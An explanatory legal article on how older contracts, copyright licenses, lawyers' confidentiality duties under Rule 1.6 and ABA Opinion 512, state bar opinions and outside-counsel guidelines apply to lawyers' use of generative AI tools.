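# How pre-AI contracts and professional duties are applied to AI systems

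## How old contracts and duties are read when a new technology arrives

Much of the law governing AI use is in contracts and professional rules written before current systems existed. A company's standing instructions to its law firms, a film studio's security terms, a health plan's description of who reviews a claim and a state's conduct rules for lawyers were all written with human workers and ordinary software in mind, and the older ones do not mention AI. Generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request, has since become an everyday office tool. Courts, bar associations and companies therefore have to decide what the old words mean when a machine does part of the work. AI agents make this harder because they plan and carry out steps toward a goal, using other software, with little human input between steps.

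Before AI, judges had to decide how older contracts applied to sound film, television, videocassettes and ebooks. Bar associations had to decide how existing professional duties applied when lawyers began storing client files on other companies' servers.

### Reading a contract that is silent

A judge interpreting a contract tries to give effect to what both parties intended when they made it. Under the California Civil Code's *Interpretation Of Contracts* (2009), the judge looks for that intention in the writing alone if possible, and clear words govern unless they produce an absurdity. Words carry their ordinary and popular sense unless the parties used them technically or a trade gives them a special meaning, a rule that the California Civil Code's *Section 1644* (2024) dates to 1872. The judge reads the whole contract together so that every clause has some effect, and gives its general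 purpose priority over particular clauses. Where the parties left a gap, the judge may imply a term that custom or reasonableness makes necessary, as long as nothing in the contract indicates otherwise. If the meaning is still uncertain, the judge reads the language against the party who caused the uncertainty, usually the drafter.

Suppose a 2015 contract forbids a translator to pass a client's documents to "any third party", and the translator pastes one into an online AI service. In the ordinary sense of the term, the company running the service looks like a third party. The clause's purpose also supports that reading if the company may keep and study the text, but much less clearly if it may not. Custom might help the translator if clients in the business have long tolerated online dictionaries and translation software. A court might even read into the contract a permission to use the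 normal tools of the job. If the client's lawyers wrote the clause and its meaning is still in doubt, a court would read it in the translator's favor.

Ambiguity also affects how a lawsuit proceeds. In *Random House, Inc. v. Rosetta Books LLC*, the federal trial judge Stein (2001) explained that under New York law, language is ambiguous if a reasonably intelligent person who has examined the whole agreement and knows the customs and vocabulary of the trade could give it more than one meaning. A judge applies clear language, but the meaning of ambiguous language is a question of fact, and the parties may bring in outside evidence such as letters and past dealings.

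All of these rules depend on the parties' intention, which is a weakness because people have no intention about something they never thought of. Under California's code, clear language governs, but a contract covers only things the parties appear to have intended to contract about, however broad its terms. Judges will therefore exclude most later inventions if they stress the limit on broad terms, but include many if they stress clear language.

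### Two old licenses, two results

Copyright lawyers have argued for decades over whether an old license covers a new technology, because licenses to use books, plays and music often outlast the technology of their day. In 1939 Igor Stravinsky accepted $6,000 to let Disney use *The Rite of Spring* in a motion picture, which became *Fantasia*. Disney released the film on videocassette and laser disc in 1991 and grossed more than $360 million. Boosey & Hawkes, the music publisher that by then owned Stravinsky's copyright, sued, arguing that a "motion picture" license did not cover home video. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, sided with Disney on that point in *Boosey & Hawkes Music Publishers, Ltd. v. The Walt Disney Company* (Leval, 1998).

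Some courts limited a license to the unambiguous core of its terms, which for a 1939 film license presumably meant showings in theaters. Others allowed any use that reasonably fell within the medium the license described, and Leval took this broader view. Stravinsky had let Disney record the music "in any manner, medium or form" for use in a motion picture, and a film on videotape is still a motion picture. It made no difference that the contract lacked a clause on future technologies, or that Stravinsky had reserved every right he did not grant.

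Leval's reasoning applies to AI better than the result does. He argued that intent is little help when the parties were not thinking about the subject, and that industry custom cannot show what they meant about a use that did not yet exist. Many years later, the witnesses may be dead and the documents lost. That leaves the wording, so a party that wants to depart from its most reasonable reading should have negotiated an exception. Leval admitted that cutting an author out of unforeseen profits was "not an altogether happy solution", but he refused to adopt a rule that favored either authors or studios.

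Disney had not yet won, because another clause made the right to record conditional on performance in theaters with licenses from ASCAP, the society that collects fees for composers. The trial judge had read it as a ban on selling tapes directly to consumers. Leval found it unclear and sent it to trial, noting that, read literally, it required only that the film be shown in two licensed theaters. Industry practice did help him interpret this clause. It was boilerplate in "countless" film licenses, and theaters had dropped ASCAP licensing after an antitrust ruling in 1948, so the publisher's reading would have kept many films out of American theaters. Custom can thus explain an old phrase even where it cannot settle whether a contract covers a new use. A clause about the old way of doing business can also matter as much as the main grant.

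Three years later Stein applied the same approach and reached the opposite result. RosettaBooks had acquired ebook rights to eight novels directly from their authors, William Styron, Kurt Vonnegut and Robert B. Parker. Random House sued, relying on contracts signed between 1961 and 1982 that gave it the right to "print, publish and sell the work in book form". Stein held that this did not include ebooks. The same paragraph of the contracts granted separate rights to book-club and reprint editions, among others, which would have been pointless if "book form" meant every kind of book. The authors had also crossed out parts of the publisher's form, and the publishing trade understood "book form" as a limited grant.

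Stein distinguished the Disney case partly because the contract there had broader wording and partly because the technology was different. He reasoned that video was a new way of distributing the same medium, whereas an ebook needs software to run and lets the reader search, annotate and follow links. The argument about technology is more contestable, because both sides agreed that the text was identical, and a reader could fairly say that a novel on a screen is still a book.

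The appeals court found Random House's argument somewhat persuasive, but it upheld Stein's refusal of a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped sales before trial. According to *Additional Developments*, a case summary in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, the judges weighed a loss of goodwill for Random House against the possible ruin of RosettaBooks. They expressly left the "ultimate merits" undecided, and the parties soon settled, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Random House Suit Brings Renewed Push for E-Book Rights in Older Contracts* (2012). So no court ever gave a final ruling on those contracts. One of the three appeal judges, Jed Rakoff, decided *United States v. Heppner*, a dispute over AI and legal privilege, in 2026.

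According to RosettaBooks' *Legal Archive* (2002), which gives one party's side of the story, Random House added express electronic-rights clauses to its standard contracts in 1994, seven years before the lawsuit. RosettaBooks treated the change as proof that the older contracts lacked those rights. Companies now adding AI clauses to their forms run the same risk, because a clause that protects them in future contracts can weaken their claims under existing ones. Older contracts can still cover a new technology if their wording anticipates it. In a 2008 case over songs associated with the punk band the Ramones, a court held that "now or hereafter known" forms of reproduction included digital downloads, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reinhardt v. Walmart Stores, Inc., et al* (2008) reports.

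These disputes were over permissions, and many AI disputes concern prohibitions, but Leval's logic applies to both. When broad contract language reasonably includes AI, the party who wants an exception has to write it, whether to keep AI out of a permission or to allow its use despite a ban on disclosure.

### Professional duties are standards

Each US state adopts its own version of the Model Rules, the American Bar Association's template for lawyers' conduct rules. North Dakota Courts' *Scope* (2006), the introductory note to that state's version, describes them as "rules of reason", which lawyers and courts should interpret in light of the purposes of legal representation. Many of the duties are broad standards, such as being competent and making "reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorized access to client information. A license for books may not cover ebooks, but a duty to take reasonable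 care applies to any technology a lawyer uses, so the argument is over what reasonable care requires.

Lawyers get guidance on how existing duties apply to new technology mostly from ethics opinions, in which a bar association answers a question about conduct a lawyer is considering. A research guide from Gonzaga University traces the American Bar Association's formal opinions back to 1924. Ethics opinions do not bind anyone. The Connecticut Bar Association's *Informal Ethics Opinions* states that the conduct rules have the force of law on lawyers, while the opinions bind neither the courts nor the state's grievance committee. The opinions still carry weight, and California courts often cite them, according to the State Bar of California's *Ethics Opinions* page.

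Advisory opinions are not binding, but disciplinary authorities can punish a lawyer who breaks the rules, up to taking away the license to practice, and a judge can sanction a lawyer for misconduct in a case before the court. The rules are not meant as a ground for clients to sue, but the Nebraska Judicial Branch adds in its version that a violation may be evidence that a lawyer fell below the proper standard of conduct. A lawyer who ignores an advisory opinion therefore takes a real risk.

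### What bar associations did about the cloud

Cloud storage was the closest earlier parallel to AI. It put confidential files on another company's machines, and the conduct rules did not mention it. Under a 2006 Nevada opinion that set the pattern, storing data on an outside server does not necessarily reveal it to anyone, and a rogue employee at the storage company is no different in kind from a rogue employee at the law firm or a burglar in the file room.

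Other states followed. In *Formal Opinion No. 2011-188* (2011), the Oregon State Bar answered "Yes, qualified" to the question of whether a firm may store files online. The lawyer must take reasonable steps to make sure the storage company keeps the material confidential, as the bar had earlier required for a recycling company that handled a firm's waste paper. The US District Court for the District of Utah has published a list of the steps each state asks for. North Carolina, for instance, tells lawyers to renegotiate a supplier's terms if necessary.

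The most detailed treatment is the Illinois State Bar Association's *Opinion No. 16-06* (2016). A lawyer had asked about using a service that would store, process and transmit client data on systems shared with other customers. The bar held that using an outside provider does not in itself breach confidentiality, provided the lawyer supervises the provider. It suggested checking the provider's security, reputation and past breaches, and requiring the provider to agree to respect the lawyer's duties and report any breach or outside request for client information. It declined to set specific requirements because the technology changes so fast. It also said that a careful choice at the start is not enough, because a safeguard that is reasonable today may become obsolete.

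Bar associations have carried this method over to AI. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) maintains that AI, including agentic AI, creates no new ethical duties and only puts the old ones in a new setting. The Illinois ARDC, the state's lawyer-discipline agency, cites the 2016 cloud opinion in its guide to generative AI and considers it plausible that the same understanding of outside suppliers should continue. The comparison is limited, however, because a storage company has little use for the contents of a file, while an AI developer may want them to develop its models.

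### Vendor terms, training and retention

The vendor terms, meaning the provider's contract and privacy policy, set out whether the provider may keep, read, disclose or train on what users enter. Training on inputs means using them to improve the provider's models, which may later reproduce part of a confidential passage for a stranger. Even a provider that never trains on a document may keep a copy for weeks or years, and during that time a hacker may steal it or a court may order the provider to hand it over.

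The terms for AI tools differ more between products than between companies. A consumer tool has standard public terms, while an enterprise tool comes under a negotiated or business contract that limits what the provider may do with the data. The same company can sell both, so a lawyer or judge can learn very little about the terms from the model's name.

The Illinois ARDC uses a finer scale of public, consumer, business-class and enterprise-grade tools, and works through a policy that a lawyer might reasonably adopt:

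- Information stripped of identifying details may go into an enterprise tool without restriction. For a public tool, the client's informed consent (agreement after hearing the risks and alternatives) is still advisable.
- Ordinary confidential information never goes into a public tool. It may go into a consumer tool if the lawyer has opted out of model training and the client has given informed consent, and into business and enterprise tools if the client has notice and a chance to opt out.
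- Medical records, financial accounts and similar data stay out of public and consumer tools altogether.

The agency also describes a case that is hard for any such scheme to handle. If a platform such as Microsoft 365 builds generative AI into its core functions, the software may process a firm's entire archive, and the firm and its clients may have no practical way to opt out. A lawyer who vetted the platform years earlier for document storage would then have an AI supplier without having chosen one.

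### Three questions that recur

Non-disclosure agreements, court orders on confidential documents and the law of legal privilege all depend in some way on whether a secret has reached an outsider, so applying them to AI raises the question of whether the AI provider is one. One answer, from the cloud opinions, is that giving data to a properly vetted supplier does not breach confidentiality. But those opinions interpret a flexible standard, and a contract or court order may instead contain a fixed list of permitted recipients.

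A professional's duties when using an AI system depend on whether it is treated as a tool, a supplier or an assistant. The user of a tool, such as a word processor, mainly has to know how it works. A supplier has to be vetted and given a suitable contract, and someone has to check an assistant's work. Lawyers' rules already blur these categories. Model Rule 5.3, on nonlawyer assistance, applies to both employees and outside suppliers, and Oregon's bar applied its version to a storage company. An AI system that drafts a court filing can fit all three categories, and a lawyer who attends only to the supplier's security will miss any errors in the draft.

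Attribution is the legal step of treating what a system did as the act of a particular person or company. Videocassettes and storage servers hardly raised the issue, because they did not make promises or decisions. When an AI agent places an order or enters a website, however, the act might be attributed to the person who gave the instruction, the business that deployed the agent or the company that built it. Under the conduct rules for lawyers, the lawyer remains responsible for the work, and the American Bar Association confirmed in its Formal Opinion 512 of 2024 that this holds when the lawyer uses AI. Parties to a commercial contract may have no such rule.

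## Lawyers' duty of confidentiality and the question of client consent

A lawyer who wants to paste a client's memo into an AI tool has to decide whether to ask the client first. Model Rule 1.6, the confidentiality rule, governs that decision. Much depends on the meaning of "reveal", which the Model Rules do not define.

### What Rule 1.6 requires

The Missouri Supreme Court's *Confidentiality of Information* (1985) is a state rule that follows the ABA's wording. Under paragraph (a), a lawyer must not "reveal" information connected with her work for a client unless the client gives informed consent. The exceptions are disclosures that are "impliedly authorized" as part of doing that work and a short list of special cases, such as preventing someone's death.

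Under the Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024), the ban on disclosure covers everything a lawyer learns while representing a client, whatever the source. According to the Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025), a lawyer can break the rule without meaning to reveal anything, if she meant to do the act that revealed it. A lawyer who enters client information into a chatbot because she misunderstands its privacy settings could therefore break the rule.

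Lawyers could hardly work without implied authorization, which lets them give a file to a colleague or set out the client's side of the story in a letter to the other party without asking the client first. A comment to the rule describes these disclosures as "appropriate in carrying out the representation".

Paragraph (c), which the ABA added in 2012, requires a lawyer to make "reasonable efforts" to prevent accidental or unauthorized disclosure of client information, and unauthorized access to it. Comment 18 lists five things to weigh: how sensitive the information is, how likely a disclosure is without further safeguards, what those safeguards cost, how hard they are to put in place, and how much they would interfere with representing clients. A lawyer who made reasonable efforts has not violated paragraph (c) even if a hacker gets in. The client can insist on stricter security than the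 rule requires, or give informed consent to looser security.

Paragraph (a) covers deliberate disclosures and paragraph (c) mostly covers accidental or unauthorized ones, so a lawyer's duty depends heavily on how an AI tool is classified. If entering a memo into the tool reveals it to the provider, the lawyer needs informed consent or implied authorization, whatever the price of a safer tool. If entering it is more like putting it in a rented storage unit, the lawyer needs only to take reasonable care, and the price of a safer tool helps determine what is reasonable.

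### Formal Opinion 512

The ABA's ethics committee applied its confidentiality rule to generative AI in July 2024, in Formal Opinion 512. The committee first set out paragraph (a) in full, including implied authorization. It then told lawyers to assess the likelihood of disclosure or unauthorized access, the sensitivity of the information, the difficulty of safeguards, and how much those safeguards would hinder the representation. Steve Leben points out in *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession*, a commentary in the digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, that the committee left out cost, the remaining factor in Comment 18.

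The committee worried most about "self-learning" tools, which train on inputs and may repeat them to other users. It held that a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool whose design could lead it to reveal that information in its answers, even indirectly. It saw a risk even in a self-learning tool that only one firm uses, because a colleague working for another client might receive the information and pass it on.

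The committee also said that to get this consent, the lawyer must give the client her best judgment about why she is using the tool, what specific risks it carries, which kinds of information she will enter, how others might use that information against the client, and what the client gains. A general sentence in the engagement letter authorizing generative AI is not enough.

A lawyer who enters no client information into an AI tool does not need the client's consent under Rule 1.6, but she may still have to discuss the tool with the client under Rule 1.4, which covers communication. The committee declined to list every situation that calls for this discussion, because the need depends on the client's expectations and the sensitivity of the matter. The engagement letter cannot replace the discussion, but the committee called it a logical place to record one.

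The committee was less clear about tools that do not learn from inputs, and lawyers have read the opinion in two ways. Keith Fisher, in the ABA's Business Law Today, read it as recommending client consent before a lawyer uses confidences in generative AI tools. Jeanne Huey, in an ABA litigation newsletter, extended this to prompts inside a firm's own closed system. Leben replies that the committee tied consent to the design of the particular tool, and that neither writer considers implied authorization. Leben's reading of the sentence on consent is better, because the sentence describes tools that could pass information on, not generative AI as a category. But Huey is right about closed systems that learn, because of the risk to a firm's other clients.

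Opinion 512 was a starting point, as the committee acknowledged when it called AI tools a rapidly moving target. Its consent requirement depends on the tool training on user inputs, which users can now often turn off. As of 2026, for example, Anthropic let consumers disable training in their privacy settings. The states have since had to decide what a lawyer owes a client when the provider does not train on the lawyer's memo but still keeps a copy.

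### Florida, Washington, Illinois and California

Florida's bar, which acted six months before the ABA, recommends that lawyers get the client's informed consent before using a third-party AI program in a way that would disclose any confidential information. This recommendation goes further than Florida's own rule seems to require, because the rule lets a lawyer disclose what is reasonably necessary to serve the client's interest unless the client has forbidden it.

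The Florida Bar drew on its earlier opinions about cloud computing, the disposal of storage devices, remote paralegals and metadata. For choosing a provider, it used the cloud-computing opinion. Under that opinion, lawyers should make much the same checks as under the Illinois cloud opinion, and also find out whether the provider keeps information or claims rights in it. For consent, the more relevant precedent was an opinion on overseas paralegals, under which the need for consent rises with the risk and depends partly on whether the client would expect the law firm to do the work itself. A program that drafts a memo resembles a paralegal in one respect, since it does more with the client's information than a storage server does.

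Florida distinguishes between outside and in-house programs in deciding whether a lawyer needs client consent. The lawyer does not need consent if no confidential information goes to a third party. An enterprise tool with a strict contract is still a third party's program, so it is in the same category as a free chatbot. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reported in December that the bar had since proposed a separate opinion on AI agents.

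Washington's bar distinguished AI tools by whether their contracts assure confidentiality. For those that do, it relied on its 2012 opinion on cloud storage, though it did not consider the two technologies equivalent. The lawyer should compare the vendor's terms with industry practice, look at the vendor's record, check whether it uses the data for other purposes, such as training, and repeat the review periodically. If the terms are good enough, the lawyer may not need to discuss the tool with the client, although very sensitive information can call for a consultation or informed consent.

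Entering client information into a consumer tool without such assurances is more like disclosing it to a stranger. Washington State Bar Association guidance describes a defense lawyer, Frank, who enters his client's name, strategy and plea negotiations into a public chatbot. The provider's employees may read the chat, and the provider may train on it. The guidance tells lawyers to keep sensitive or privileged information out of public tools. It does not suggest that Frank should have obtained his client's consent and then gone ahead.

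Another of its examples is harder to reconcile with the rest. Lola, a personal injury lawyer, uses a tool that her firm has bought, trained and tested, and never mentions it to her client. The bar faults her for, among other things, entering his confidential information without his approval, though it has just explained that lawyers may not need to discuss a tool with clients if it has proper assurances. The bar does not say what the firm's contract with the vendor provides, so a careful lawyer could read the example as requiring consent even when a tool has those assurances, or as involving a tool that lacks them.

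The Illinois Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC), which sorts AI tools and client data into tiers, relies mainly on a comparison between AI tools and cloud suppliers. It notes that informed consent appears in two places in Rule 1.6 and its comments. Under paragraph (a), a client consents to a disclosure, which lawyers have not typically understood to include processing by an outside vendor. Under Comment 18, a client consents to do without a security measure that the rule would otherwise require. The ARDC finds the second kind of consent particularly useful for AI. A lawyer would therefore mainly seek consent when a tool's protections are too weak for the sensitivity of the information, such as when putting medical records into a business-class tool that lacks the full set of enterprise safeguards.

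The Illinois ARDC compares its notice and opt-out approach with the state's health-information exchange. In 2012, the exchange's governing authority decided that an opt-out system would give patients more choice without requiring formal consent from each one. The ARDC concedes that the health example does not apply directly to law practice. It also warns that consent is an extra safeguard and does not shift risk from lawyer to client, so a lawyer who picks a careless provider cannot rely on the client's consent.

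The Illinois ARDC's sample forms differ from the boilerplate that the ABA rejected. In the sample notice, the firm promises not to use free or personal versions of ChatGPT, to keep a current list of its AI tools, and to honor written requests to opt out. The sample consent form covers a single named matter and sensitive personal information. The notice is general, but the agency recommends using it without the consent form only where it thinks the lawyer does not need consent.

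In August 2025 the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider writing parts of its AI guidance into the rules of professional conduct. An ethics committee proposed amendments in March 2026 (ABA Journal, *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*). The June version, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would add a comment defining "reveal" to include exposing confidential information to a technological system, such as an AI tool, if this creates a substantial risk that someone will use the information in a way inconsistent with the lawyer's duty. To judge that risk, the lawyer would consider retention, training, security and who can gain access.

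This definition does not classify AI providers as either cloud suppliers or strangers, because the same provider could be either, depending on the product. It also adds a judgment about risk to paragraph (a), whose text in the Model Rule contains none. Under the California wording, a lawyer who enters a memo into a low-risk tool has not revealed anything and needs no exception. The proposal is still open for comment, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists January 12, 2027 as the new deadline.

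The California State Bar replaced its 2023 guidance in May 2026. As Leben quotes it, the new guidance says a lawyer generally must not enter confidential information into a tool that "may present material risks to confidentiality or security" without informed consent. *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Elser, leaves out the words about material risks, which makes the rule look stricter than it is, as if it required consent for all AI.

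Other bodies have been more relaxed, or at least more general. The Texas ethics committee warned lawyers in 2025 against unnecessarily avoiding technology that could save clients a lot of time and money. North Carolina's bar allows lawyers to use AI if they make reasonable efforts to protect confidentiality. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, cover confidentiality separately from disclosure and consent. Because the states differ, a New York City bar committee wants a national framework in the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

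### Near-ban or reasonable care?

The strict reading starts from how providers handle data. Cathy Gellis, a lawyer who teaches on AI and legal ethics, argues in Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026) that nobody can yet presume a lawyer's use of AI complies with the rules, because AI tools tend to collect, keep and reuse whatever they can reach unless designed not to. She concludes that a lawyer must make sure a tool does not have "the ability to mishandle or misappropriate client data". This comes close to prohibiting consumer tools without contractual limits, since a lawyer has no way to make sure they meet that requirement.

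Leben, a former Kansas appeals judge who now teaches professional responsibility, thinks the profession reads more into the rules than they require. His main precedent is a 1999 ABA opinion on unencrypted email. The ABA knew that an online service's administrators could read users' messages, but federal law and the providers' own policies limited when they did so. It concluded that lawyers could use email for ordinary matters without asking the client. It observed that mail carriers also reserve the right to open packages, and people still consider the mail fit for confidential letters.

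Leben argues from this that if the provider's access is narrow and incidental to the service, the lawyer has not revealed anything, and paragraph (a) does not apply. Even if she has revealed something, he argues, the disclosure is impliedly authorized because it was appropriate to doing the client's work. Either way, she must still take reasonable care under paragraph (c), which tolerates some remaining risk. On his reading of Comment 18, she weighs how much a further safeguard would reduce the risk against its cost. A client with unusually sensitive information is entitled to stronger safeguards, and in some matters the lawyer should use an enterprise tool or no AI at all.

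The wording of the rule supports him on several points. Paragraph (a) has an exception for implied authorization, so consent cannot be the only way for client information to leave the firm. Rule 1.6 does not require a negotiated contract. Comment 19, on sending messages, covers how far the law or a confidentiality agreement protects their privacy, so an agreement is one source of protection among others. A duty to remove a tool's ability to mishandle data is also much heavier than a duty to make reasonable efforts. The ABA wrote in 2017 that lawyers are not "the guarantors of data safety". Florida, however, allows lawyers to use AI only where they can "reasonably guarantee" compliance with their duties, a phrase that Leben considers stricter on its face than the rule.

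Leben's argument is weaker where it relies on Comment 18 to justify entering the memo. That comment explains paragraph (c), which covers accidental disclosure and unauthorized access, whereas pasting a memo into a chatbot is deliberate. If doing so reveals the memo to the provider, the cost of a better tool has no obvious place in the analysis, and the disclosure has to be justified by implied authorization. Whether a disclosure is appropriate to the work depends partly on what the client would expect, and many clients do not yet expect their lawyer to use a personal chatbot subscription. The email precedent is also an imperfect fit, because a federal statute restricted what email administrators could do, while the limits on a consumer AI provider come largely from its own terms, which it can change. Leben accepts this and tells lawyers to check the current terms. He also acknowledges that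 no formal opinion has yet explicitly stated his conclusion.

Leben agrees with the strict side that a tool that trains on client information and may repeat it calls for informed consent, and the strict side does not object to properly designed tools under contract. They disagree about consumer tools with training switched off, limited retention and standard terms the lawyer could not negotiate. Paragraph (a) does not settle that case. The answer could depend on details such as whether the provider's staff may read conversations and for what purpose, which is roughly the inquiry California has proposed.

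### The burden on small firms

Leben's strongest practical argument is that ethics rules that implicitly assume an enterprise contract would put solo lawyers and their clients at a financial disadvantage. A large firm has procurement staff, security officers and lawyers who can negotiate retention periods and audit rights with an AI company, while a solo lawyer may have only the published terms, the on-screen settings and her own habits. She would have to either break the rules or do without AI, in which case her clients would pay for the extra hours. Leben adds that the minimum standard would rise every time a vendor released a more expensive and more secure version.

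Comment 18 gives this argument a basis, since three of its five factors are cost, difficulty and the effect on clients. Bar associations have applied these factors to small firms before. In 2018 the Illinois State Bar Association doubted that many solo or small-firm lawyers could keep pace with email-tracking software. But according to Leben, no formal ethics opinion has considered cost in the choice between consumer and enterprise AI tools. Washington's bar, for example, distinguishes between the two without asking whether every lawyer can afford the safer one. The Alabama State Bar acknowledges that resources and risks vary with a firm's size, but applies the same obligations to all firms.

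Two things weaken Leben's argument. First, a solo lawyer's client has as much to lose from a leak as a large firm's client, and the rule doesn't give poorer clients less confidentiality. Second, lawyers can choose a business-class tool instead of a consumer subscription or an enterprise contract. Companies typically sell these tools at list price, without negotiation. The Illinois guide uses them as its baseline, and according to 2Civility's *ARDC Guide for Illinois Lawyers on Implementing AI Responsibly*, the agency developed the guide with solo and small-firm lawyers in mind. If a modest business subscription gives most of the protection, Comment 18 suggests that a lawyer should buy it, because the extra cost is small compared with the reduction in risk. Leben's argument then supports the narrower and more persuasive claim that lawyers don't have to buy the top tier.

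Some protections are also free. Leben describes a personal injury lawyer with thousands of pages of medical records and a deadline. She could open a separate workspace for the task, upload only the records she needs, have the AI system write summaries that use pseudonyms, carry only the summaries into her main file and delete the rest. She would have to do all of this herself even with an enterprise contract.

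### One memo and four tools

Suppose a solo lawyer has a four-page memo about a client's dispute with a supplier. It names both companies and gives the lowest settlement the client would accept. She wants an AI system to cut it to one page for the client's directors.

She could use a free chatbot whose standard terms allow the provider to keep her text and train on it. Under Opinion 512 she needs the client's informed consent, and after a proper explanation most clients would refuse. The tool would save her perhaps an hour, while a leak of the settlement figure could ruin the negotiation. Florida's bar recommends asking for consent, while Washington's bar and the sample policy in Illinois would keep the memo out of the tool. Even Leben would not defend this use without consent. Another comment to Rule 1.6 allows lawyers to discuss hypothetical cases as long as the listener is not reasonably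 likely to identify the client or the situation. Even with the names removed, a memo full of dates, products and prices may fail that test.

If the lawyer pays for a personal subscription and turns training off, the authorities differ on whether she may use it. Leben would probably let her go ahead once she had read the terms and removed any details the summary didn't need, starting with the settlement figure. The Illinois sample policy also requires the client's informed consent. In Washington, she would have to find a promise of confidentiality in the terms, and a setting that stops training is not quite the same as such a promise.

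The contract for an enterprise tool might forbid the provider to train on a lawyer's text, and require it to delete the text after a fixed period and report breaches and subpoenas. A provider bound by such terms resembles a cloud supplier, and Opinion 512's reason for requiring client consent is absent. Illinois lawyers would give clients notice and a chance to opt out, a Washington lawyer might not need to mention the tool, and a cautious Florida lawyer would still ask for consent. All of them should check that the contract covers the product they are using, and whether the tool learns from the firm's own documents. If it does, one client's settlement figure could appear in a colleague's draft for another client.

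She could also download a model and run it on the firm's own machine. Nothing goes to a third party, so Florida's bar does not require consent and the argument about "reveal" largely disappears. But the duty of reasonable care remains, and she alone is responsible for security. The Illinois ARDC classifies these installations as it does other tools, and puts a model in the consumer category if someone with little experience runs it on a personal computer with default settings and no proper encryption. A thief who took such a computer could read the memo. The agency also warns that running one's own model carries the heaviest operational burden. For a lawyer with no technical help, a well-chosen supplier may protect the client better than her own machine does.

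A client can overrule the lawyer's choice of tool. Under Comment 18, the client can demand security measures beyond those the rule requires, and companies that regularly hire law firms often include such demands in their standing terms.

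## Outside-counsel guidelines: client terms on vendors, consent and billing

Outside-counsel guidelines are the standing terms that a company, insurer, university or public agency sets for the law firms it hires. They cover who may work on a matter, how the firm handles documents, what it must report and which charges the client will pay. A large firm may work under dozens of sets at once. Using an AI tool can breach these terms even if the lawyer complies with every ethics rule on confidentiality.

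### How the guidelines bind a firm

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, publishes its terms in its *Outside Counsel Deskbook* (2025). The Deskbook and a signed legal services agreement together form what the agency calls a "mutually binding contractual relationship" with the firm. The firm must follow every requirement unless the FDIC waives it in writing, which it rarely does. Under the University of California's *Guidelines for Outside Counsel*, firms certify each year that they comply, and a lawyer signs a statement on every invoice that all the work complied. A lawyer who used a forbidden AI tool and then signed would have broken the contract and made a false statement to her client.

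Clients seldom need a court to enforce these terms. The university can reduce or refuse payment, or stop hiring the firm. The FDIC can audit bills it has already paid, demand refunds, and end the relationship for any reason or none. A judge might read an ambiguous clause against the client that drafted it, but few firms will sue a good client over the meaning of "vendor". In practice the client's own lawyer decides what the clause means, so a firm in doubt does better to ask that lawyer.

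### Old clauses and a tool they never mention

The University of California's guidelines for outside counsel do not mention AI, but several of their clauses could apply to it. One forbids a firm to remove university files from its office without written permission. The clause belongs to a passage about law firms that reorganize or dissolve, and its evident purpose is to stop departing lawyers from taking the files with them. Read literally, it might also cover pasting a file into a chatbot, which sends a copy to another company's servers, but that reading would also require written permission to take a file to court.

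The FDIC's *Confidentiality Agreement for Legal Subcontractors, Consultants or Other Third-Party Vendors* commits the signer to protect sensitive information that it receives through the agency's outside lawyers for one numbered legal matter. An AI provider that receives an FDIC memo is a vendor in the ordinary sense. The provider of a consumer tool will not sign a form for one lawyer's case, and an enterprise provider may offer only its own contract. If the FDIC insisted on the form, it would exclude consumer tools without mentioning AI.

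Clauses on subcontracting fit AI systems less well. In an older version of its Deskbook, the FDIC told firms that they "may not subcontract any legal work" without written authorization. A lawyer who prompts an AI system and checks the draft has licensed software rather than hired someone to do legal work, so on the natural reading she needs no authorization. The clause more plausibly applies if the firm sends 50,000 documents to a company that uses AI to sort them and returns the results, because the firm is then paying an outsider for the finished work.

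The University of California's *Office of General Counsel Billing Guidelines* require written approval before a firm retains a "third party vendor or consultant". The examples given are experts, mediators, court reporters, subcontractors and e-discovery vendors, which host and search documents for a lawsuit. E-discovery vendors are the closest of these to AI providers, since they also run client files through software. But a firm usually hires all of them for a particular case, so "retaining" a vendor describes buying an AI tool for the case well and using a firm-wide AI subscription that predates it poorly.

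Staffing clauses are similar. The university must approve every lawyer in advance, and under the University of Missouri System's *Outside Counsel Guidelines* the supervising attorney should approve staffing changes. An AI system is neither a lawyer nor a member of staff, so the wording of these clauses does not cover it. Their purpose might still apply, because a client approves people in order to know whose judgment it is buying and at what rate. If an AI agent researches and drafts a brief that the approved partner only skims, the client has received something it did not approve, even though every name on the bill is correct. Under California's billing guidelines, the university also pays hourly fees only for approved timekeepers whom the firm employs directly, so a firm could not list an AI agent on the bill at $200 an hour.

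Data-security terms may not cover how an AI provider uses client information. The information security chapter of the FDIC's Deskbook includes a section on encrypting sensitive information in transmission. Most AI services encrypt the connection, so a firm can use them and comply fully with such a term. But the provider has to decrypt the text to process it, and an encryption clause does not limit what the provider does with it afterwards.

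The rule against charging for overhead applies to AI most easily. In a 2009 version of its Deskbook, the FDIC already expected firms to cover the cost of computer software in their hourly rates. It now refuses to pay for software that is "used generally by the firm or to support multiple clients", which describes an AI subscription. The University of California explicitly lists "AI-assisted legal practice tools" among the expenses it disallows, beside Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal research databases.

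An old clause in the University of California's guidelines supports the use of AI. The university asks each firm to find ways to work more efficiently with information technology, and it assumes that firms continually adopt new technology. The clause does not permit lawyers to give the university's files to anyone, but it makes it hard to argue that the rest of the guidelines ban AI by implication.

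### What the FDIC rewrote

In November 2025 the FDIC issued a revised Deskbook with a new clause on AI. A firm must give written notice before using generative AI on an FDIC matter, and must never enter sensitive information or FDIC work product into a tool that operates in an "open environment". The firm does not need the FDIC's consent, but the FDIC reserves the right to limit the firm's use of AI. Auditors judge past payments by the Deskbook in force when the FDIC paid, so the new clause does not apply to earlier payments.

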